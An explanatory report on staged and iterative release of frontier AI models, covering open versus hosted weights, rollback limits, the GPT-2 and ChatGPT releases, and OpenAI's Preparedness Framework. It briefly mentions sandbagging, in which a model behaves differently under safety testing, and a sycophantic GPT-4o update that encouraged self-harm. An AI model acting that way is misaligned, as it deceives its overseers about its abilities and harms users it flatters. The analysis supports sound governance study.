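# Staged public release of frontier AI models and the limits of reversing it

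## What releasing a model means and what reversing a release would mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, rarely release a new one to everyone at once. They admit some users first, hold back some functions, look for faults and then widen access in steps. This is usually called staged release. OpenAI uses a related term, iterative deployment, for releasing successive models to the public and using what it learns from each to prepare the next. Both practices assume that a company can correct at least some of its mistakes. How far it can do so depends on what it released and what reversing the release would involve.

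### Weights, models and products

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a modern AI model as a network of small calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples. The resulting weights contain what the model has learned. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs little. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from the American company Meta, take up about 405 gigabytes at one byte per weight and fit on an ordinary external hard disk. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it.

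Most people use a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers, and never handle its weights. They reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that because every request passes through the provider's machines, the provider can identify users, cap their requests, block them at any time, and change the model without notice. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can keep the same version for as long as they like, and the developer doesn't see what they do with it.

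Someone who downloads a model still needs the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end NVIDIA processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers, although users can also rent the hardware. More recently, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, its open-weight model of July 2026. Hardware requirements are far lower for small models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Some of the models that DeepSeek, another Chinese company, distilled from its R1 model run on a personal computer.

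A model is also different from the product around it. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and content processing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier ChatGPT as a model (first GPT-3.5, then GPT-4) working with a content filter. Such a filter is a safeguard, meaning a measure that limits misuse. Other safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers that block requests, and checks on accounts.

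A company can replace the model behind a product several times, and it can build several products on one model. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 share an underlying model but differ in their safety constraints and in who may use them. When a company says it has withdrawn something, it may have withdrawn a model, one of several products, or a single function.

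### Solaiman's scale of release

How much of a model a company can take back depends first on how much it released. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws on releases from 2018 to 2022 to arrange the release options in six steps, from closed to open.

At one end of the range of release options, a fully closed system is available only within the developer, sometimes only to a single team. DeepMind's language model Gopher was an example. The developer has full control, and outsiders can judge the system only by the samples the developer publishes. The next step is gradual or staged release, in which the developer releases the system in parts and, between releases, watches for malicious use and studies possible harms.

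With hosted access, the public uses the model through a simple interface and can do little more than enter a request and get a result. The image generator Midjourney works this way. The developer can filter outputs and block any user. With API access, outsiders can also query the model directly from their own software and in some cases fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 in this form. The developer can still see what each account is doing and limit the rate of requests.

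The developer of a downloadable system releases its weights but may withhold other components, such as the training data. The developer can no longer monitor how people use the system, and users can weaken or disable its safeguards. The developer of a fully open system releases the weights, data, code and documentation. The standard example is BLOOM, a multilingual language model built by a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers. The developer's remaining control is mostly the licence, which is hard to enforce against people whom nobody can observe.

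Solaiman sees benefits in openness, which makes outside auditing and research easier and counters the concentration of power in a few large companies, but it also reduces control over risk. Control falls most sharply when someone first downloads the weights. At every level from fully closed to API access, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can tighten access as easily as it loosened it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of these things for a copy that someone has downloaded.

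Staged release doesn't fit well on this scale because it describes a change in access over time, while the other steps describe levels of access. Solaiman classifies GPT-2 as a staged release but notes that it would count as downloadable today. A newer table of access levels in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no staged level and gives API access with fine-tuning its own level. The report treats staging separately, as a way of reaching progressively larger groups. That seems clearer, since a developer staging a release moves along the scale and can stop or reverse at any point before releasing the weights.

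### Three ways to stage a release

A developer can widen access by size of model, by group of users or by function.

Developers first staged releases by model size. OpenAI published GPT-2 in 2019 in four versions, from smallest to largest, over nine months. This method requires a family of models in which the smaller ones are less capable, including of causing harm. Licences can also get stricter as models get larger. Alibaba, for instance, gave permissive terms to the smaller models in its Qwen2 family and stricter ones to the larger.

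A developer that stages by group gives different people the same model at different times. During trusted access, only vetted organisations or people may use the model, or some of its functions. General release then opens it to any customer. Solaiman calls selecting users gating and finds it easier to enforce on a hosted model, where the developer keeps the right to revoke access. Gating a download is much weaker because a recipient can pass the file to someone the developer never approved. Solaiman still counts it as a guardrail because it makes sharing harder.

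Restricting functions gives a provider the finest control. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list restrictions a provider can impose when a released model turns out to be dangerous. It can withdraw the ability to fine-tune, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, cut it off from web browsing and other tools, stop it from setting itself new sub-goals, or cap the number of requests per hour. They meant these as emergency measures, but a provider can also launch a model with tight settings and loosen them as evidence comes in. In practice, providers often combine restrictions on user groups and functions. For example, Mythos 5.1 has restricted access and different safety constraints from Fable 5.1.

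For an open-weight model, staging has to happen before the weights are published. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recommend a period of partial access in which the developer can watch for unexpected uses and revise its safeguards or its plan to publish. They read the technical documentation of 16 prominent open-weight models and found no mention of staged deployment as a safety measure, though they warn that this does not prove the developers skipped the step.

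Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, on 27 July. Whatever the purpose of that gap, it was short by the standard of Solaiman, who estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years.

### Four things that "reversing a release" can mean

Reversing a release can mean ending access to the model, restoring an earlier version, recovering every copy, or undoing the effects of its use. A company can succeed at one of these and fail at another, and what it can achieve differs between hosted and open-weight models.

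| Meaning of "reversing" | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Ending access | Possible: the provider can block one user, one function or everyone | Partly possible: download sites can remove the file, but existing copies still run |
| Restoring an earlier version | Possible: the provider changes the version for all users | Possible only for users who choose to switch |
| Recovering every copy | Seldom necessary: outsiders hold no copy unless the weights leak | Impossible in practice |
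| Undoing the effects of use | Impossible, though the provider may be able to trace and warn users | Impossible, and the developer seldom knows whom to warn |

The two main ways to end access to a hosted model are suspension, which is temporary, and retirement, which is planned and permanent. In two early cases, companies acted quickly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues add that other businesses had not had time to depend on either one, and they worry that companies will hesitate more once many applications rely on a model. Solaiman specifies that Meta withdrew Galactica's public demo. Taking down a demo ends access to a model only if there was no other way to reach it.

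With open weights, the nearest equivalent is removing the file from sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse. Removal does little to stop a determined person, who needs only one copy stored or posted elsewhere.

Rollback means replacing a released version with an earlier one. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show where it works. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version was sycophantic (too eager to agree with and flatter its users) and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to a previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues counted. If a comparable fault had emerged in that model,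 OpenAI could have published a corrected file and urged people to install it, but each user would have decided whether to do so. This is also one of the attractions of open weights, because nobody can replace a version that a user has tested and relies on.

Hosted and open-weight models differ most when reversing a release means recovering every copy. A hosted model's weights normally never leave the provider, so there is nothing to collect unless somebody leaks or steals them. Published weights can be on any number of private disks, and no list of them exists. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional", meaning that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself,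 and the document begins its case with a long account of their benefits. Supporters and critics of open weights largely agree that developers lose control of the weights they release, but they disagree about whether the benefits justify that loss.

Hosting helps much less with what remains, the effects of use. Suppose a company updates its hosted chatbot on a Monday morning, and the new version is too quick to tell people that they can stop taking a prescribed medicine. Each day, 200 people follow that advice. After complaints accumulate, the company decides on Thursday morning to restore the previous version, which it manages within a day. No copy of the faulty version remains in circulation, but 600 people have already acted on its advice by Thursday morning, and up to 200 more do so during the rollback. A quicker rollback would have spared only some of those last 200.

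The company can still try to limit the damage. O'Brien and colleagues include notifying customers and offering them a remedy in the follow-up to an incident, and a provider that keeps records of conversations has some chance of finding the people affected. A person who hears in time may start taking the medicine again, but the warning comes too late for anyone who has already fallen ill. If the company had published the same update as open weights, even this partial repair would mostly have been impossible because, as Tse and colleagues stress, developers can't see how a model is used once its weights are out. The company would not have known whom to warn, and the faulty model would have kept giving bad advice wherever someone still ran a copy.

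## How early release came to be described as a learning period

OpenAI has described two very different releases as ways to learn. In 2019 it held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for up to nine months while it and outside researchers studied the risks. Much of that study came before each wider release. In November 2022 it announced ChatGPT, opened it to the public immediately and asked users to report problems, expecting to learn from the release itself. It has since defended learning this way as a safety policy.

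### GPT-2's four stages

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. Developers count the size of such a model in parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, most of them OpenAI staff, give this timeline for the four versions:

| Month in 2019 | Size released | What OpenAI published with it |
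|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes and a simple detector of generated text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

OpenAI feared that people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts on social media. Larger versions tended to write more coherently, so OpenAI expected the danger to grow with size. Waiting between releases would let it use what it learned from a smaller model to decide whether and how to release the next one. It would also give researchers time to build defences, and the public time to learn to trust written text a little less.

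In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) recalls that OpenAI at first gave a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration. Many academic researchers thought its warnings were exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt.

OpenAI gathered evidence by watching what people did with the model sizes it had published and by giving research groups private access to the larger ones. Its partners were Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin, and a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute. Under the standard agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research and couldn't pass it on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and share any manuscript with OpenAI 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety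 grounds.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether larger models would fool more readers. They first picked the most readable outputs by hand. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's fake news credible about 66% of the time, against about 75% for the two larger models, close to the rating for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger sizes, all continuing the first sentence of a news report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each size, 200 people read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest model to the largest. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant. Some readers noticed errors and explained them away,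 and none of their comments suggested that a machine had written the story.

OpenAI also tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple classifier that looked at words and word pairs was right 88% of the time on text from the smallest model but only 74% on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November OpenAI had adapted RoBERTa, a different language model, into a detector that was right about 95% of the time on the largest model's text. Half of the test texts came from GPT-2, however, and the detector's flags would be wrong more often where GPT-2's text was rarer. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of a forum's 10,000 posts, a detector that errs 5% of the time on both kinds of text would catch 95 of them, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 posts that people wrote. People would therefore have written about five of every six flagged posts. OpenAI expected platforms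 to also need other signals, such as how quickly an account writes.

To study a more deliberate kind of misuse, the Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist). The resulting models reproduced the vocabulary and, for the most part, the views of each source. In a small test, Grover, an existing detector, missed text from these models much more often than ordinary GPT-2 text. But it hardly ever mistook human writing for machine writing, so an analyst who saw it flag even one or two per cent of a network's posts would have some reason to suspect that a language model had been used.

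OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which it attributed to press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and the people involved showed little technical understanding. It found no large-scale misuse. Solaiman and colleagues drew only limited conclusions from this, since governments and sophisticated criminal groups don't plan their work on public forums. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

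This evidence gave stronger support for the last step than for any general conclusion about harm. The 774-million-parameter model was already public when OpenAI made its November decision, so the company mainly needed to know how much more harmful the 1.5-billion-parameter model would be. Kreps and McCain found little difference between the two on the one news story they tested. The forum monitoring was weaker evidence because few people outside OpenAI had its largest model to misuse.

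### The replication of GPT-2

A close copy of the largest model had been public since August. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience in language modelling, trained their own model of 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted the published code for Grover, which can generate text and detect machine-generated text. Following OpenAI's description, they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with more than three upvotes. Google supplied the computing, worth about $50,000, through a research programme. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried.

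The students gave two reasons for publishing the weights. The first was that many other people could do the same work, so withholding the model would not protect anyone for long. The second was that a model like GPT-2 was the best available tool for detecting text from similar models. OpenAI's results are evidence against the second reason. Its RoBERTa detector outperformed a GPT-2 detector of the same capacity, and anyone could train a detector on the sample outputs that OpenAI had published in May.

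Their first reason is stronger, and OpenAI largely conceded it. Once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the smallest version, withholding the larger ones could not stop a motivated group from reproducing them. The earlier stages had helped the students, who used the text-encoding tool that came with the smaller models. But someone who can copy a model may still choose not to publish the copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would release his own replication and changed his mind after talking to researchers. OpenGPT-2 shows that withholding the model delayed public access by about six months, from February to August, and that delay may still have been useful.

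OpenAI and those trying to replicate GPT-2 knew little about each other's work. OpenAI reported that it had been largely unable to find out how far replication efforts had progressed. The Brown students wrote to GPT-2's developers several times with technical questions, without success. A company deciding how long to delay a release needs to know how close others are, and OpenAI was mostly guessing. Today two students could not afford to copy a frontier model, so how long a delay remains useful depends mainly on rival companies.

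### From GPT-3's API to ChatGPT

When OpenAI switched to API access with GPT-3 in 2020, it no longer had much reason to release a model one size at a time. It could change the model while people were using it, so it didn't have to finish its studies before letting outsiders use the largest model.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". OpenAI (2022) wrote that it wanted to get feedback from users and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It acknowledged in the announcement that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, that its answers could change when a user rephrased a question, and that it would sometimes follow harmful instructions. Users could report bad answers in the chat window and enter a contest to win up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI particularly wanted to hear about harm in ordinary use and about risks it hadn't thought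 of.

Other companies were more hesitant. DeepMind had recently built a similar chatbot, Sparrow, but decided not to release it for security reasons, as The Decoder noted in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Google was letting people try its LaMDA model only in a test environment.

VentureBeat called ChatGPT an "early demo" on launch day, but it reached one million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune (2023). UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch, as Reuters reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). About 13 million people visited it on an average day that month, more than double the December figure. These are outside estimates, but even if they were much too high, ChatGPT would still have had far more testers than GPT-2 ever did.

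OpenAI made ChatGPT by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022, and customers were already using GPT-3.5 when ChatGPT launched that November. The model itself was a smaller step than the rest of the launch, which mostly changed the chat interface, the price and the number of users.

### What a label such as "preview" changes

In software, a beta is an unfinished version that a developer gives to outside users so that they can find faults. "Preview" suggests early access to something the company may still change, withdraw or start charging for, and "experiment" suggests that the company hasn't promised to keep the product. These words have no fixed meaning for AI models, and each company decides when to use or drop them.

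The label is still useful. Someone who sees "research preview" has fair warning to expect mistakes and not to build a business on the product, and may be more willing to report problems. The label may also help the company by making people more forgiving when something goes wrong.

But a label doesn't change what the model can do or how many people can use it, and only people who open the product see it. Suppose a landlord asks a preview chatbot to draft a letter ending a tenancy, and the chatbot gives a notice period that is a month too short. The landlord has seen the warning but doesn't check the notice period. The tenant receives a letter with the landlord's name on it, has no reason to suspect that a chatbot wrote it, and moves out a month before she has to.

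A release can be called an experiment without being one. An experiment normally has a question, a limited group of participants and an end point. OpenAI's agreements with its GPT-2 partners had most of these features and provided for an evaluation period and a final report. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI asked for feedback but set no limit on the number of users, no end date and no condition for stopping.

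### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI argued more fully for iterative deployment on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). It uses AGI to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Three arguments support this conclusion. Laboratories can't foresee how people will use a model, society needs time to adapt, and several small steps are safer than one large one. These arguments don't all support the same kind of release, and some have stronger evidence than others.

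### Can laboratories foresee real use?

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far", and concluded that planning without experience is very difficult. GPT-2 is a reasonable example. OpenAI had worried about disinformation, but over nine months it mostly saw people use the model to complete code, correct grammar, write poetry and play games.

A more recent case is better evidence because OpenAI found actual faults. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole run of the model's work, and then restored limited access. It counted the experience as support for iterative deployment.

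The case shows that using a model reveals failures that tests miss. However, a limited group inside the company found these failures, so the case supports early access for some people, but not yet for everyone.

Critics of OpenAI's 2025 post raised this point. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, told Nolan that the policy was an excuse to release products without "properly sandboxing" them first. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that gradual rollouts can expose the public to harmful behaviour before the company has dealt with it. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, objected that it was strange for OpenAI to rely less on theory when it could use all the tools it had.

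OpenAI's position is less extreme than these criticisms imply. In the same post, OpenAI committed to assessing models before and after deployment, and it considered testing risky models in secure settings or limiting them to trusted users. But it described those restrictions as possible future measures for when the risks were higher, and Nolan noticed that the post never mentioned staged deployment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about when a company should extend access from a small group to the public, and the claim that laboratories can't foresee everything doesn't settle that.

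### Does release give society time to adapt?

OpenAI's second argument, made in 2023, is that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one" because people and institutions outside the company can experience the technology for themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulation "while the stakes are relatively low".

In 2019, OpenAI had also wanted to give society time to adapt, but it did so by holding back the larger GPT-2 models. By 2023, it expected the public to adapt by using the models. Both approaches can work, and the newer one has some merit because most people learn little about a technology they have only read about. But contact with generated text doesn't automatically make people wary of it. Readers in the Cornell study found errors in GPT-2's stories and then found reasons not to worry about them.

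The harder problem is that a release can shorten the time available. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studies costly signals. These are statements or actions that show what someone intends because they would lose something by not following through. One of its case studies, on language models, discusses ChatGPT, which OpenAI had meant as a fairly inconspicuous preview. The paper suggests that OpenAI probably saw no need to publish detailed safety tests because customers already had GPT-3.5. Instead, the launch became a sensation and appeared to push rivals into frantic corner-cutting. It also drew attention away from the careful account of risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4 about four months later. The paper contrasts this with Anthropic, which delayed its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable.

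Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board when it appeared. According to Axios (2023), media reports named the paper as one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The board removed Altman that November, but he soon returned. Toner's position gave her both knowledge of the company and a stake in the dispute, but it doesn't affect the main point that a company can't promise society a gradual transition when it controls only its own releases.

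One defence of OpenAI is that the technology was coming anyway. DeepMind and Google already had chatbots, and ChatGPT let teachers and legislators see what such systems could do before more powerful ones arrived. That is probably true, but the launch probably also made competitors hurry. It is hard to know whether the public gained or lost time overall, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited. OpenAI acknowledged the danger in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment.

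### Are small steps safer than one large one?

OpenAI's third argument is that regular releases mean it less often has only "one shot to get it right". A company that releases a slightly better model every few months can make smaller mistakes and correct them. If it instead worked in secret for ten years and then released an enormously powerful model, its first serious mistake could be a disaster.

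This works only if each model is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. The mistakes also have to be small enough to recover from, and the company needs time to fix them before its next release.

Trager doubted the first condition. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them, and that some of OpenAI's future systems could differ significantly from earlier ones. OpenAI similarly conceded in its 2025 post that insights from earlier models and training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In 2023, it expected that even a transition to AGI that started slowly would probably go quickly in its final stages. If so, models will change most between releases when mistakes are most dangerous.

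ChatGPT raises another difficulty for gradual release. It was a modest technical advance on models that OpenAI's customers already had, but it was one of the largest steps any software company had taken in the number of people it reached. A company that tracks only its model's abilities could believe it is moving gradually while its users increase from thousands to millions.

Small steps are still better than large ones, other things being equal, but it is unclear when to stop taking them. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, but it didn't say there how it would recognise the shift. By 2025 it was citing its Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

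### The dispute over what GPT-2 taught

OpenAI's 2025 post also changed how the company described its own history. OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI arriving in a sudden leap. On that view, the only way to practise for the leap was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as the example. The wording seems to have been stronger at one point, since *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a version with the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power".

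Miles Brundage, a co-author of the 2019 report and later OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. In posts that Nolan quotes, he wrote that none of the caution about GPT-2 came from a belief in a sudden leap. He said OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each stage, and that many security experts had thanked it. He called the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment.

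Brundage was defending his own work, but the 2019 report supports his account of why OpenAI delayed the release. Solaiman and colleagues justified the delay by the risk of fake news, impersonation and abuse, rather than by the prospect of AGI arriving suddenly. But Brundage goes too far when he calls the two approaches entirely consistent, because OpenAI kept the largest GPT-2 from the public while its partners studied it, whereas it launched ChatGPT to everyone and did much of its learning afterwards.

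Brundage was more worried about the future than about 2019. He thought the new version of the story placed the burden of proof on people who want to wait. They would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger; "otherwise, just keep shipping". The GPT-2 evidence can't justify that rule. OpenAI found little misuse of the smaller models while it was holding back the largest one, but that could be because its caution worked. It's also possible that the danger was never large, or that few people who wanted to do harm had the skill to use GPT-2. A company can learn little from either of these last two explanations about a far more capable model that anyone can operate by typing a question.

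### Whether the public agreed to be testers

Chaudhry's strongest criticism was moral. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry would be allowed to do it.

The comparison fits some industries but not others. A drug company must run trials with informed volunteers before selling a new medicine, but software companies have for decades shipped unfinished products and let customers find the faults. Much of the disagreement is about whether a chatbot is more like a medicine or a word processor. That depends on what people use it for, and some people use the same chatbot for both medical questions and office letters.

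ChatGPT's early users gave partial consent. They chose to open an account, and OpenAI had published a list of known faults, but it was also looking for unknown faults, which it couldn't warn them about. Volunteers in a medical trial can't be warned about unknown risks either, but they have a doctor watching them and a plan for stopping if things go badly.

The objection is much stronger for people who never used ChatGPT, such as the tenant with the landlord's letter. They had no account to close and no warning to read, and OpenAI couldn't have asked each of them for permission. That doesn't by itself make the release wrong. Builders of roads and factories don't get consent from everyone they affect, and a rule requiring it would deprive people of useful products. When individual consent is impossible, societies usually rely on public rules and independent inspection.

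OpenAI accepted some of this in 2023. It called for public consultation on major decisions about AGI and said it was important for companies like itself to undergo independent audits before releasing new systems. Those proposals answer Chaudhry better than a preview label does, because they would let someone other than the company decide whether the public should bear the risk. ChatGPT launched before OpenAI made them, and its users learned about the risks from the company running the test.

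### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty behind these arguments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, a town could have planned around cars cheaply in 1900, when hardly anyone foresaw the traffic. Doing so now is expensive because its houses, shops and jobs are spread out along the roads.

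Iterative deployment is meant to escape this dilemma by getting the knowledge early. A company releases a model while the stakes are low, sees what goes wrong, and corrects it before people depend on the technology. But the release also creates that dependence, because each new user who may reveal another fault may also start to rely on the product. ChatGPT went from one million users to an estimated 100 million in less than two months, which left little time to learn from the first million before the rest arrived.

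Hosting a model makes it easier to correct, but not necessarily easier to withdraw. OpenAI could keep correcting ChatGPT's answers however many people used it, and it had promised regular updates from the start. It could not so easily reverse the decision to offer a public chatbot once millions of people were using it and competitors were preparing their own. Few people came to depend on GPT-2, but OpenAI could never take back the weights after releasing them.

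Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply if they prove wrong. For a hosted model, that favours starting with a limited number of users and adding more only after the company has dealt with the problems they found. But a smaller group will use the model in fewer ways and miss some of its faults. How many they miss depends heavily on whom the company lets in first.

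## How companies decide who gets a new model first

Before a company releases a new model, it tests what the model can do, compares the results with danger levels it set in advance, and chooses safeguards. It then decides who gets access first and what has to happen before it lets in more people. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on much of this process, and in 2026 each also restricted, delayed or held back important models. The policies explain some of those decisions, but many depended on the companies' judgement.

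### Testing what the model can do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of AI ability that might cause such harm: biological and chemical skills, hacking, and the improvement of AI itself. To be tracked, each had to meet five conditions. The harm must be plausible, measurable and severe, it must not have been possible in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. The last condition is the most relevant to staged release, because a company that waits to see such a harm will act too late.

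OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score on each would suggest that the model has become dangerous. The testers want to know how much a determined attacker could get from the model, so they use a version that hardly ever refuses requests, choose its most powerful settings and connect it to the best supporting software they have. An ordinary version might refuse a dangerous request that it could have answered, and some users would find a way around the refusal. OpenAI still treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, because people often find better ways to use a model after its release.

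If the automated tests are inconclusive, OpenAI can investigate further, for example by asking experts to try to misuse the model or by having outside evaluators run laboratory studies. It is also researching sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use. Where it can't design a test that overcomes this, it plans to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

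### The High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI then compares the results with two thresholds: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
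| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

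OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a model with High abilities. A model at the Critical threshold needs such safeguards even during development. In April 2025 OpenAI had not written the standards for Critical safeguards, and it promised to halt further development of any model at that threshold until it had written them.

Experts can disagree about which threshold a model has reached, even when they have the same test score. Suppose a model breaks into four of ten practice networks. One expert might say the six failures show it can't yet attack well-defended targets. Another might answer that a criminal can try ten thousand networks and needs to break into only a few. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, weighs the evidence and decides what to recommend.

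A company can also add safeguards before it is sure a model needs them. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections against use in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. According to CNBC's *Anthropic adds Claude 4 security measures*, Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. Stricter safeguards tend to block some harmless requests too, but adding them early makes the company less dependent on one doubtful test.

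### Choosing safeguards and first users

Next, OpenAI's staff write a report on how someone could cause severe harm with the model and how they plan to prevent it. OpenAI gives three possible reasons for thinking a malicious user would fail. The model may reliably refuse to help, monitoring may catch the user before the harm becomes too great, or the people with access may be very unlikely to attempt such harm. OpenAI calls this last case trust-based access.

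Limiting access lets a company release a model before its other safeguards are ready for everyone, because a small group of known users is less likely to include someone who would misuse it. Suppose one user in 100,000 would want to use a new model to break into a bank. If 50 million people can use it, about 500 of them will want to do this, and the refusals and monitoring have to stop them all. A group of 300 employees at known security firms probably includes no one like that, so the company mostly has to worry about stolen passwords and the occasional dishonest employee.

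Trusted access is especially useful in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw in a hospital's software and a criminal who wants to exploit it must both find it first. A classifier that sees only the request can't easily distinguish between them, but a company that has checked who they are has a better chance. Biology may be different. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders there, but that refusals can more easily reduce the risk without hindering defenders.

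Choosing trustworthy users does much less to prevent harm that nobody asked for. An honest security engineer's model could still attack the wrong company, for example. OpenAI considers this danger separately, looking for evidence that the model follows instructions, that people or software can catch and stop its actions, or that it lacks the permissions to do serious damage.

OpenAI's framework sets no timetable for widening access, but OpenAI has to review its reports when release conditions change so much that the reports no longer apply. If it had judged a model safe mainly because it trusted the 20 companies with access, it would need a different reason before opening the model to the public. For example, it might have improved the model's refusals, or the companies might have fixed many of the flaws the model was good at finding.

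### What the policies leave to judgement

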